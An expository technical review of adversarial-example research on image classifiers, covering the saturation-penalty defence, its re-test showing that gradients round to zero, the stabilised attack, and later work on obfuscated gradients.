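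Nayebi and Ganguli inferred from the switch-like behaviour that many parts of the dendritic tree are either far below or far above threshold, where a small change in the input has little effect. This inference depends on how much of the tree is in these states at any moment, and they gave no measurements of that. A branch just below its threshold is very sensitive, since one more active synapse can set off a spike.

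Nayebi and Ganguli borrowed only the operating regime of dendrites, in which the summed input lands on a flat part of the activation curve. They did not build dendrites into their networks. Each unit in the first layer of their fully connected networks still adds up all 784 pixels, and for given weights an attacker can move its sum exactly as far as before.

### A penalty from saturating autoencoders

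Gu and Rigazio's layer-by-layer contractive penalty had lowered accuracy on clean images, and the computation it requires grows with the number of connections between two layers. Nayebi and Ganguli wanted a method that needed less computation, so they chose a simpler penalty from *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (Goroshin and LeCun, 2013), for which computation grows only with the number of units.

Goroshin and LeCun wanted an autoencoder that reproduces only inputs resembling its training data, and were not working on adversarial examples. An autoencoder that learns to copy any input has learned nothing specific to its training images. Activation functions with flat regions can prevent this. If the hidden units are saturated, the output stays the same when the input moves away from a training example, so the reconstruction error grows with the distance. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the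 saturation penalty shrank the region that the autoencoder reproduced well to a narrow zone around the training points.

The penalty charges each unit for the distance between its input $z$ and the nearest point where the activation function is flat:

$$\phi_c(z) = \inf_{z' \in S} |z - z'|, \qquad S = \{z : \phi'(z) = 0\}.$$

A ReLU is flat for all negative inputs. A unit with a negative input is already in the flat region and incurs no penalty, while a unit with a positive input $z$ is a distance $z$ away from it. The penalty for a ReLU is therefore $\max(0,z)$, which is the ReLU itself. A saturated ReLU outputs zero, and Goroshin and LeCun point out that the penalty turns their model into a sparse autoencoder, which penalizes hidden units for being active. A ReLU never levels off for positive inputs, so it has no counterpart to a dendrite that is far above threshold.

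The sigmoid's derivative never reaches zero, so $S$ is empty and the definition gives no value. For functions of this shape, Goroshin and LeCun suggested using the size of the derivative as the penalty. Nayebi and Ganguli did so, with

$$\phi_c(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z)).$$

They added the penalty to the ordinary classification loss and summed it over every unit in every layer:

$$J + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L+1} \sum_i \phi_c\big(z_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

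The sum includes the logits in layer $L+1$, because this worked best against FGSM. For a sigmoid network, the penalty pushes the logits away from zero in both directions, so it can saturate the softmax as well as the hidden units. In the last layer of the convolutional network, the penalty on each logit is the logit itself, so negative logits reduce the sum. This choice is hard to interpret, because subtracting the same number from all ten logits lowers the penalty without changing any class probability.

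Two properties of the penalty matter for robustness. For a ReLU, it doesn't reward distance from the steep region: a unit at −0.001 costs as little as a unit at −10, although a tiny change in the input can switch the former on. For a sigmoid, training can reduce the penalty just by making the weights larger. Goroshin and LeCun compared their penalty with the contractive one, which for a single layer is

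$$\sum_i \phi'(z_i)^2 \, \|W_i\|^2,$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights into unit $i$. The saturation penalty leaves out the weights. Consider again the sigmoid unit with $s = 0.1$ from the first section, and use the gain to stand for the size of its weights. The contractive penalty charges the square of the unit's sensitivity, which is the derivative times the gain.

| Gain | Saturation penalty | Derivative times gain |
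|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.197 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 |

Raising the gain always lowers the saturation penalty, but at first it increases the contractive penalty. As before, the higher gain does not protect against adversarial examples, because it does not move the midpoint.

Goroshin and LeCun had seen this happen in a demonstration with unconstrained weights, where training scaled the weights up until the steep part of the activation function was effectively narrower. In their image experiments, they prevented it by making the encoder and decoder share weights or by fixing the length of the decoder's weight vectors. Nayebi and Ganguli describe no such constraint, and they report that the weights in their saturated networks covered a larger range than those in ordinary networks. The larger range fits an increase in gain, but it doesn't rule out a real shift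 of the midpoints.

The penalty also interferes with learning, since a saturated unit passes back almost no gradient. If $\lambda$ were large from the start, many units would saturate at their random initial weights and stay there. Goroshin and LeCun therefore raised the weight of the penalty from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and trained for 30 passes through the data at each value. Nayebi and Ganguli also found a gradual increase essential. They raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.74 in steps of 0.001 for the sigmoid network, but only to $3.99 \times 10^{-8}$ in steps of $10^{-10}$ for the fully connected ReLU network. The convolutional network needed the least tuning, with $\lambda$ raised to $10^{-5}$ in a single step. The values for sigmoid and ReLU aren't comparable, because the penalty on a sigmoid unit is at most 0.25, while the penalty on a ReLU unit has no upper limit.

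### Results on MNIST

Nayebi and Ganguli trained three kinds of network on MNIST. Two were three-layer multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer below. One used sigmoid units and the other ReLUs, with whichever number of hidden units between 200 and 2,000 performed best. The third was a ReLU convolutional network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, each followed by pooling, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units.

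They compared ordinary training, adversarial training on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, and training with the saturation penalty. The attack was FGSM with a budget of 0.25, the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments. The table gives accuracy on clean test images and on FGSM versions of them.

| Network | Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
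|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid MLP | Clean | 97.6% | 92.27% | 97.01% |
| Sigmoid MLP | FGSM | 0% | 81.71% | 94.43% |
| ReLU MLP | Clean | 98.1% | 92.29% | 95.24% |
| ReLU MLP | FGSM | 0.41% | 91.04% | 94.59% |
| Convolutional network | Clean | 99.35% | 99.32% | 99.33% |
| Convolutional network | FGSM | 5.62% | 83.83% | 98.45% |

Saturation worked best on the convolutional network, where accuracy under attack was almost 15 percentage points higher than with adversarial training and clean accuracy was only 0.02 points lower than with ordinary training. On the ReLU perceptron, accuracy under attack was 3.6 points higher than with adversarial training, and clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

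Adversarial training with FGSM was the natural comparison in March 2017, but not a strong one. Later that year, Mądry and colleagues presented a PGD-trained network that set a higher standard, with 95.6% accuracy under FGSM at the larger budget of 0.3. The saturated convolutional network still compares well with it, but the two perceptrons are slightly less accurate, even at a smaller budget.

The small effect of the attack is more telling. A change of 0.25 to every pixel is half of what it takes to turn any image grey, yet the convolutional network and the ReLU perceptron each lost less than one point of accuracy. An attack that left most of the images unchanged would have produced much the same figures. Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained saturated networks of their own and found that the attack did leave most images unchanged, as they reported in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection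 of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. A transfer attack, which takes its gradients from a different network, could have raised the suspicion earlier that the original attack was failing. Nayebi and Ganguli mentioned in their introduction that adversarial examples transfer, but they reported no such test.

### Attacks with more steps

A curved or stepped loss surface can mislead a single-step attack like FGSM, so Nayebi and Ganguli also ran targeted attacks with many steps. They started from an image $x_0$ that the network classified correctly, chose a wrong class $t$, and repeatedly moved the image so as to lower the loss for that class:

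$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha_k \nabla_{x} J(x_k, t).$$

They set the step sizes $\alpha_k$ with Adam, a common optimiser for training networks that adapts each step to the recent gradients. From each source class they took the image the network was most or least confident about.

Attacks on ordinary networks usually produced the target class in fewer than 10 steps, but several attacks on saturated networks never succeeded. One attempt to turn a 3 into a 7 still failed after 30 million steps, the longest run. The image kept changing, and its average distance from the original grew steadily before levelling off. The attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it could in principle have reached a genuine 7. Its failure therefore suggests a fault in the search rather than a robust network.

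Nayebi and Ganguli then tried L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients to choose better directions. Szegedy and colleagues had used it to find the first adversarial examples. On the ordinary sigmoid perceptron, it reached every target class, usually within one or two iterations. On the saturated one, it failed in most cases within 1,000 iterations, even when it started from the images the network classified with the least confidence. It succeeded only five times from those classified with the most confidence. The trend was similar for the ReLU perceptron, but they gave no L-BFGS results for the convolutional network, which had the best score under FGSM.

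A more sophisticated optimiser such as L-BFGS isn't necessarily a more independent test of a defence, because it estimates curvature from the same gradients that FGSM and Adam use. Anything that makes those gradients useless therefore defeats all three attacks.

### Separated clusters

To explain the robustness, Nayebi and Ganguli first examined how each layer represents different digits. They took 100 test images of each digit and, for every pair of the 1,000 images, measured the average squared difference between the units' outputs in a given layer. Images of the same digit produced nearly identical outputs in both ordinary and saturated networks. Outputs for different digits were much further apart in the saturated networks, increasingly so in deeper layers. They reasoned that an attacker would need a larger perturbation to move an image from its own cluster across the boundary into another.

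The measurement shows a larger distance between hidden representations, but the size of an attack is measured by the distance between images, which a higher gain doesn't change. Suppose a sigmoid unit has a sum of 0.4 for a 3 and −0.4 for a 7. Its outputs are 0.60 and 0.40, and the squared difference is 0.04. If training multiplies the unit's weights by 25, the sums become 10 and −10 and the squared difference is practically 1. The clusters are now 25 times further apart by this measure, but the same change in the pixels still moves the unit from one side to the other. The wide separation is therefore consistent with real robustness, but it would also appear in a network whose decision boundaries had not moved.

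### Flat input-output maps

The next analysis measured how far the network's output moves when the image moves. The output is a list of ten class probabilities $p$, and Fisher information provides a standard way to measure distance between two such lists that are nearly the same. Expressed in terms of the logits $z$, it gives the matrix

$$G_{ij} = p_i\,\delta_{ij} - p_i p_j,$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. If a small step $dx$ changes the image, the logits change by $dz = A\,dx$, where $A = \partial z/\partial x$. The distance $dl$ that the output moves is then

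$$dl^2 = dx^\top A^\top G A\, dx = \sum_i p_i\,dz_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i\,dz_i\Big)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. Variance is a sensible measure of change here because raising all logits by the same amount does not change the probabilities and gives a variance of zero.

Nayebi and Ganguli gradually blended the network's most confident image of one class into its most confident image of another, for example a 1 into a 7, and computed $dl$ along the way. On an ordinary network, $dl$ varied smoothly. On a saturated network, it was close to zero almost everywhere, with a sharp peak where the predicted class changed. An image can therefore change a lot with little effect on the output, which they thought would probably hinder attackers who follow gradients.

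They also computed the singular values of $A$, which measure how much the network stretches small steps along perpendicular directions in the input. At a class transition, several of these values rose in the ordinary network, but only one rose in the saturated network. An attacker would then have few directions in which small perturbations grow in the saturated network.

Random networks stretch the input space everywhere if their weights vary a lot and shrink it everywhere if their weights vary little. Trained networks do both, shrinking the space in the middle of each class's region and stretching it near the boundaries. Nayebi and Ganguli found that this pattern is extreme in saturated networks.

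These plots describe the map accurately but are a poor guide to the size of an adversarial perturbation. With only two classes, the formula reduces to $dl = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,|dz_1 - dz_2|$. Suppose a small change in the image moves the gap between the two logits by 0.1. At the decision boundary, $dl$ is 0.05. Where one logit exceeds the other by 10, the same change gives a $dl$ of 0.0007, because the softmax is saturated. A network can therefore have a flat map merely because its logits are large, as the distilled networks of Papernot and colleagues did.

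Every path from full confidence in one class to full confidence in another has a Fisher length of at least $\pi$, so a network that is flat along most of the path must be steep in a short stretch that covers nearly all of that length. Robustness depends on how close this stretch comes to the image in the worst direction. Nayebi and Ganguli took their measurements along straight lines between two typical digits, but an adversarial perturbation normally leads to a much nearer part of the boundary.

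Nor does a single sensitive direction offer much protection against an attacker who can find it, though random noise would mostly miss it.

### Heavy-tailed weights

Most weights in the saturated networks were close to zero, but a few were very large in magnitude, both positive and negative in the sigmoid network and mainly negative in the ReLU network. Excess kurtosis measures this pattern. It is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and grows with the share of extreme values, and it was much higher in every layer of the saturated perceptrons.

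The strengths of connections between neurons in the brain have a similar distribution. Buzsáki and Mizuseki (2014), in *The log-dynamic brain*, argue that synaptic strengths, firing rates and many other quantities in the brain are strongly skewed rather than bell-shaped. *Highly Nonrandom Features of Synaptic Connectivity in Local Cortical Circuits* reports far more weak connections than strong ones, but a heavier tail of strong connections than an exponential distribution would produce. Nayebi and Ganguli asked whether such weights might protect against adversarial examples without saturation.

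They answered with a linear classifier that has two prototypes, $w_1$ and $w_2$, with $w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0$. It assigns an image to the prototype with the larger overlap. Take an image identical to the first prototype, $x = w_1$. The first class leads by

$$w_1 \cdot w_1 - w_2 \cdot w_1 = \|w_1\|_2^2.$$

A perturbation $\eta$ changes this lead by $(w_1 - w_2)\cdot\eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\epsilon$, the attacker does best by giving each entry the full size $\epsilon$ and the sign of the matching entry of $w_2 - w_1$. The lead then falls by $\epsilon\,\|w_2 - w_1\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The classifier makes a mistake once this exceeds the original lead, so the smallest budget that works is

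$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{\|w_1\|_2^2}{\|w_2 - w_1\|_1}.$$

The numerator is a squared Euclidean length and the denominator is a sum of absolute values, and the two can differ greatly in high dimensions. For a vector of length 1 with $n$ entries, the absolute sum ranges from 1, when only one entry is nonzero, to $\sqrt{n}$, when all entries are equal, which is 28 for MNIST. Heavy-tailed weights lie in between, with a smaller sum than Gaussian weights of the same length, so they increase $\epsilon_{\min}$.

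To find out by how much, Nayebi and Ganguli drew random prototypes with 20,000 entries from a family of distributions with adjustable kurtosis. They divided $\epsilon_{\min}$ by the average size of an entry in $w_1$ to compare the perturbation with the typical brightness of the image. They report that this scaled value rose by almost 40% from the Gaussian case to the heaviest tails. When they drew the entries from the weights of a saturated network instead, the value was up to 300% higher than with weights from the same layer of an ordinary network.

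The 40% figure looks too high. With so many entries, the scaled value settles near $\mathbb{E}[w^2] / \big(\mathbb{E}|w|\;\mathbb{E}|w-w'|\big)$, where $w$ and $w'$ are independent draws. This is 1.11 for a Gaussian and approaches 1.36 for the heaviest tails in the family, a rise of about 22%. Perhaps the 40% was measured from 1 rather than from the Gaussian value. Much of the rise comes from the scaling, since heavy-tailed vectors of a given length have a smaller average entry. At fixed length, $\epsilon_{\min}$ increases by only 8%, and the FGSM tests used fixed, unscaled budgets.

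The derivation is also limited because it uses an image that is an exact copy of the weights. The image's few bright pixels coincide with the few large weights, which gives the correct class the largest possible lead. The lead is smaller on an image that matches the weights less well, and although heavy tails reduce the attacker's influence, the classifier may rely on pixels that happen to be uninformative. High kurtosis was not enough to protect whole networks either. Brendel and Bethge saw a similar increase in kurtosis in their saturated networks, which still failed under a corrected version of FGSM.

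### Many small changes or a few large ones

Whether heavy-tailed weights help at all depends on how one measures the perturbation. Consider a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a lead of $s$ for the correct class. If the attacker's budget limits $\|\eta\|_p$, the most that $w \cdot \eta$ can change is $\epsilon\,\|w\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The two norms are called dual to each other. The smallest budget that overturns the decision is therefore

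$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{s}{\|w\|_q}.$$

For $L_\infty$, where every pixel may change a little, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$. For $L_2$, it is the length $\|w\|_2$. For $L_1$, which limits the total change over all pixels, it is the largest absolute weight, because the attacker does best to put the whole change on one pixel. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) obtains the same dependence on the dual norm for models that predict numbers instead of classes. In its setting, an attack of strength $r$ adds $r^2\|w\|_q^2$ to the expected squared error of the true model.

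Two weight vectors illustrate the effect on an MNIST image. Both have length 1 and a lead of 1. One spreads its weight evenly over all 784 pixels. The other, an extreme case of heavy tails, has a weight of 1/4 on each of 16 pixels and zero on the rest.

| Smallest successful perturbation | 784 equal weights | 16 equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$: change to every pixel | 0.036 | 0.25 |
| $L_2$: Euclidean distance | 1 | 1 |
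| $L_1$: total change | 28 | 4 |
| Number of pixels, if each may change by 1 | 28 | 4 |

Concentrating the weights makes the classifier seven times harder to fool with small changes to every pixel, but seven times easier to fool with large changes to a few. Its robustness in Euclidean distance doesn't change. A dendritic branch that 10 or 20 synapses can switch on has a similar weakness, since an attacker who controls those synapses controls the branch. Nayebi and Ganguli tested attacks of limited size only under $L_\infty$, the distance for which heavy-tailed weights are an advantage.

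Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) studied the opposite case in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. A spammer wants to change as few words of an email as possible, and someone hiding malware in a PDF file can add keywords but can't easily remove any without breaking the file. The researchers trained linear classifiers to detect spam and PDF malware, using several penalties on the weights. Accuracy fell most slowly under attack when the penalty limited the largest weight, which keeps the weights similar in size. On MNIST, they altered a 9 until the classifier labelled it an 8. Evenly sized weights again gave better protection against a few large changes, while a standard classifier, whose penalty limits the Euclidean length of the weights, did better against many small changes measured in $L_2$.

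In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved an upper bound on the accuracy of linear classifiers under FGSM, which tightens as $\|w\|_1$ grows. They found that sparse weights did not help these classifiers against $L_2$ attacks. For nonlinear deep networks, they found through analysis and experiments that moderate sparsity improved robustness to both $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks, but removing too many weights made the networks easier to attack again.

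## April 2017: the re-test that traced the robustness to zero gradients

An attack may fail against a defence for a superficial reason that a small change to the attack would fix, so in July 2016 Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to find out why an attack failed before trusting the defence. Brendel and Bethge did this for saturated networks in April 2017. They did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they trained their own three-layer networks with the saturation penalty, using sigmoid units in one version and ReLUs in the other.

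Brendel and Bethge's networks reproduced the apparent robustness. Under ordinary FGSM, the sigmoid network scored 96.6% and the ReLU network 98.0%, slightly above the 94.43% and 94.59% in the original paper. They then examined the gradients and found that more than 98% of the elements were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero. The remaining elements were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal.

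FGSM leaves an image unchanged if its gradient is zero. If that happens to 97.9% of the images, the attack can lower accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, whatever its budget, so the accuracy measured under attack was in effect the accuracy on clean images.

The tiny size of the remaining elements doesn't affect FGSM, but it does affect attacks whose step length depends on the gradient's size. Plain gradient descent would move those pixels $10^{16}$ times more slowly than usual. Adam largely cancels the gradient's scale by dividing the gradient by its recent size, but it adds a small constant to the divisor, $10^{-8}$ by default. Once the gradient is far below that constant, Adam's steps shrink too.

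### A worked example with 100 inputs

A network can have no usable gradient and still be easy to fool, and this can happen even with a single unit. Suppose the unit has 100 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and its output is $\sigma(ks)$, where $s$ is the weighted sum and $k$ is the gain. An output above one half means class A. An image in class A has a sum of 5, and an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1.

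The attacker's best choice is to lower every input with a positive weight and raise every input with a negative weight, each by 0.1. The sum then falls by $100 \times 0.1 = 10$, from 5 to −5. This changes the label at any positive gain, because $ks$ has the same sign as $s$. But the slope at the original image depends heavily on the gain.

| Gain | Output before the attack | True slope with respect to $s$ | Slope in single precision | Output after the attack |
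|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 |
| 2 | 0.99995 | 0.000091 | 0.000091 | 0.000045 |
| 10 | $1 - 1.9\times10^{-22}$ | $1.9\times10^{-21}$ | 0 | $1.9\times10^{-22}$ |

At gain 10 the output is $\sigma(50)$. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so the computer stores this output as 1. Software commonly computes the sigmoid's slope from the stored output $y$. In the machine-learning library TensorFlow, for example, *tf.raw_ops.SigmoidGrad* multiplies $y$ by $1-y$, which is exactly zero when $y = 1$. All 100 elements of the gradient are then zero and FGSM returns the original image, although a change of 0.1 per input would have reversed the decision.

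The computed slope is zero because the computer rounds $y$ to 1 before the subtraction. Single precision could represent the true slope, since it can hold positive numbers down to about $10^{-45}$. The equivalent formula $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$ avoids the subtraction, and with it FGSM would get the right sign for every input.

Rounding also affects the two ends of the curve differently. The computed derivative is zero for inputs above about 17, but on the negative side only for inputs below about −103. At −50, for example, the output $y$ is $1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ and $1-y$ rounds to 1, so their product is still positive. Double precision raises the upper limit to about 37, so the derivative at an input of 50 is still zero.

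A better formula for the derivative would not be enough for a deep network, because the gradient includes the product of the derivatives of successive layers. Three units in successive layers, each with an input of 50, contribute a factor of about $7 \times 10^{-66}$, which is too small for single precision to represent.

### Computing the gradient at a lower gain

In the example, an attacker can simply compute the gradient at gain 1, where every element has the right sign, and use the resulting image against the unit at gain 10. Brendel and Bethge's stabilised attack did this for whole networks:

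1. Lower the gain of the trained network, so that its units move off the flat parts of their activation functions.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at this lower gain.
3. Use the signs of this gradient to build the FGSM image.
4. Give the image to the original network, with its original gain, and record the label.

| Network | Accuracy under ordinary FGSM | Accuracy under stabilised FGSM |
|---|---|---|
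| Sigmoid | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The last step of the procedure is essential because the low-gain version is a slightly different network, and an image that fools it might not fool the original. Lowering the gain of one unit doesn't change its decisions, but when the gain of hidden sigmoid units is lowered, units that had been almost binary pass on intermediate values, and the layers above respond differently. The results count against the defence because the saturated network itself misclassified the images. A failure of the stabilised attack would have proved much less, since a gradient from the low-gain version can point the wrong way for the original.

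Lowering the gain can't restore the gradient through a ReLU whose input is negative, because the derivative there is zero at any gain. But it does make the logits smaller, so most of the gradient recovered in the ReLU network presumably came from the softmax, where the factor $p - e_y$ no longer rounded to zero. One FGSM step gives only an upper bound on robustness, so the remaining 8.4% may include images on which a longer attack would have succeeded.

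Carlini and Wagner had used a similar fix on defensive distillation nine months earlier, when they divided the logits by the temperature, and later attacks on binary networks rescale the logits too. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how much to rescale. While the network still classifies the image correctly, the main part of the cross-entropy gradient is

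$$(1-p_1)\,\nabla_x (z_2 - z_1),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the largest and second-largest logits and $p_1$ is the probability of the leading class. If the leading logit is ahead by 20, then $1-p_1$ is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and single precision can round $p_1$ to 1 and lose the whole term.

Yu and colleagues compare this term with the largest rounding error, which they put at $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers and $2^{-52}$ for 64-bit numbers. They multiply all logits by $t/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the current lead, so the lead always becomes $t$. A large $t$ saturates the softmax again, while a small $t$ shrinks the whole gradient. With only two classes, the best compromise maximises $t/(1+e^t)$, which gives $t \approx 1.28$. An earlier version of the method used $t = 1$, chosen by experiment.

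Yu and colleagues report that their loss produces stronger attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than several established losses. The problem Brendel and Bethge diagnosed therefore still affected robustness tests in 2025. But rescaling the logits fixes only the last step of the network, and would leave saturated sigmoid units in the hidden layers as flat as before.

### Flat at the image, steep close by

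Nayebi and Ganguli had expected the flatness of their networks' input-output maps to hinder attackers. It hindered those who relied on the computed gradient, but it was a poor indicator of the distance to the decision boundary. In the worked example, the smallest budget that brings the unit to its midpoint is the sum divided by the total absolute weight, $5/100 = 0.05$. This budget is the same at every gain, while the slope at the image drops from 0.0066 to about $10^{-21}$ as the gain rises.

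The slope at one point describes only the effect of very small changes around that point, so a limit on the slope throughout the neighbourhood would be more useful. If the output can fall by at most $L$ per unit of budget, the attacker needs a budget of at least $0.5/L$ to lower it from 1 to one half. But the steepest part of $\sigma(ks)$ has slope $k/4$, so a higher gain weakens this guarantee. At gain 1, $L = 25$ and the guaranteed minimum budget is about 0.02. At gain 10, $L = 250$ and the minimum falls to 0.002, even though the unit is far flatter at the image itself.

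The steep part is also easy to miss. As the attacker's best perturbation grows from 0 to 0.1 per input, the output at gain 10 drops from 0.99 to 0.01 within about 9% of the path. A random perturbation is very unlikely to reach that stretch. If each input changes by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the sum typically moves by about 0.6, but the computed slope stays zero until the sum has fallen by about 3.3. PGD's random starting points would therefore not help against this unit.

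Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, used the same gap between slope and distance to criticise CLEVER, a robustness score meant to estimate a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation. The score is computed from gradients at random points around an image, which are used to estimate how fast the network's output can change.

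Goodfellow's counterexample takes an ordinary, undefended network $g$ and puts a staircase function in front of it:

$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ceil}(cx)}{c}.$$

With $c = 255$, the staircase only reduces the input to 8-bit precision, so the network behaves almost as before and remains just as easy to fool. But $h$ is flat except at its jumps, and random samples practically never land on a jump, so all the measured gradients are zero and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. The theory behind the score excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which satisfies the theory. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a non-zero gradient arbitrarily small.

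Goodfellow cited Brendel and Bethge's result as a case where rounding in sigmoid units had already made gradients vanish in practice. He also pointed out that a user who gets a good score has no warning that this has happened.

### Attacks without a size limit

The 30-million-step attempt to turn a 3 into a 7 was already a hint that the original paper's attacks were failing, because with no limit on the size of the change, an attacker could have replaced the 3 with a real 7.

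One of the straight-line blends in Nayebi and Ganguli's own analysis of the saturated sigmoid perceptron ran from an image of a 3 to an image of a 7, and the predicted class changed along the way. If the 30-million-step attack was on the same network, it failed to find a region with a different predicted class that could be reached by simply mixing two images.

The same reasoning applies when the attacker will accept any wrong label. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) says accuracy should fall to 0% under an attack that can set every pixel to 0.5, because no classifier can recognise a digit in a uniform grey square. If the network's label for the grey square is correct for some images, an attacker with no limit on pixel changes can choose a different picture for those.

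Brendel and colleagues built their Boundary Attack around this fact. They say that finding a misclassified image to start from is trivial in most cases. To reach a particular class, the attack starts from a real image of that class. Such an attack on the 3 would have succeeded before its first step, although with a very large perturbation, and its steps would then have made the perturbation smaller.

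When an unlimited attack fails, the search has missed images that are known to exist. Later checklists for evaluating defences list this as a warning sign. The failure doesn't show how close the nearest misclassified image is, because a network could have both a distant boundary and useless gradients. For the saturated networks, the evidence of nearby adversarial examples comes from the stabilised FGSM results.

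### Gaps in the re-test

Brendel and Bethge concluded that nobody had yet shown the robustness of saturated networks to be more than a numerical effect. This leaves open whether saturation gives a small real benefit. Accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget can't settle that, because it doesn't measure how far each image is from the decision boundary.

Brendel and Bethge also did not re-test the convolutional network, which had the best result in the original paper. Its accuracy barely fell under attack, so zero gradients are a likely explanation there too. Without the original code, they could not be sure that their perceptrons exactly matched Nayebi and Ganguli's, but the similar scores under ordinary FGSM make a large difference unlikely.

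The failure of the targeted attacks in the original paper is harder to explain than that of FGSM. A saturated softmax can stop FGSM by reducing the factor $p - e_y$ to zero, but a targeted attack that lowers the loss for class $t$ has the factor $p - e_t$ instead. When the network is certain of the original class, this factor is +1 for that class and −1 for the target, so the softmax does not block the attack and the obstacle must lie in the hidden layers.

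The zero-gradient explanation fits the sigmoid perceptron well, but it fits the ReLU perceptron less obviously, because an active ReLU passes the gradient on in full. Nayebi and Ganguli still saw a similar trend with the ReLU perceptron. The penalty may have left too few units active on a given image. In the 30-million-step run, the image also kept changing before it settled, so its gradient can't have been zero throughout.

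The comment also does not address the argument about weight kurtosis. That argument concerns a linear classifier and does not depend on saturated units or computed gradients, so the finding that the gradients had rounded to zero neither supports nor refutes it.

A decision-based attack could have measured the distance to the decision boundary without gradients. Brendel and colleagues ran one, the Boundary Attack, on distilled networks in December 2017, but they reported no test on saturated networks. FGSM failed completely on the distilled networks, while the Boundary Attack succeeded with a median squared change per pixel of 0.0042 on MNIST, compared with 0.0036 for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 the median was $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ for the distilled network and $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ for the ordinary one, which makes the distance about 1.5 times as large for the distilled network.

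Nayebi and Ganguli do not appear to have published a reply, and no independent group seems to have replicated either experiment. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compared several defences but omitted theirs because it excluded methods that depended even partly on the architecture or that worked by rejecting adversarial examples.

The closest thing to a follow-up is a modified defence in Fontana (2021), *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons*. Fontana accepts that Brendel and Bethge broke the original method and attributes this to large weights, which let a modest perturbation move a unit from one flat region to the other, as in the example with 100 inputs. Fontana therefore rescales each unit's positive weights to add up to 1 and limits the total size of its negative weights to 1. The modified defence uses a sigmoid activation function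 with a fixed gain of 8 and a training term that rewards saturation.

Rescaling the weights does not help by itself, because it shrinks the sum and the attacker's effect on it by the same factor. But when the scale of the weights and the gain are both fixed, training can no longer saturate a unit by making it steeper and has to move the sum further from the midpoint. A budget of $\epsilon$ can shift the sum of a first-layer unit by at most $2\epsilon$. A unit with a sum of 0.5 has an output of 0.98, and an attacker needs a budget of at least 0.25 to bring it to its midpoint. The input to the sigmoid also stays within about ±8, well short of the point where single precision rounds its derivative to zero.

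| Budget on MNIST | Ordinary training, FGSM | Fontana's method, FGSM | Fontana's method, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 0.1 | 29.4% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 81.3% | 77.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 71.4% | 56.9% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, and PGD lowers it more than FGSM does, so the gradients in Fontana's network evidently carry some information. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues did much better at a budget of 0.3, with 89.3% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starts. Fontana's method also adds a filter on each unit's inputs and a second training term that encourages units to respond to inputs that occur together, so its results don't isolate the effect of saturation.

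## From 2018: how masked gradients are classified and detected

Attacks on saturated networks and on defensive distillation had failed for much the same reason. Numbers in the gradient had rounded to zero, and a small change to the attack restored them. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that useless gradients were common in other defences too. They examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that standard attacks could not follow. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

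### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong. Step functions cause them, and so does numerical instability.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or its input. Each gradient describes a single random version of the network, and the next run will use a different one.
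- Vanishing or exploding gradients usually come from defences that evaluate a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next evaluation. The chain of derivatives becomes so long that the product shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

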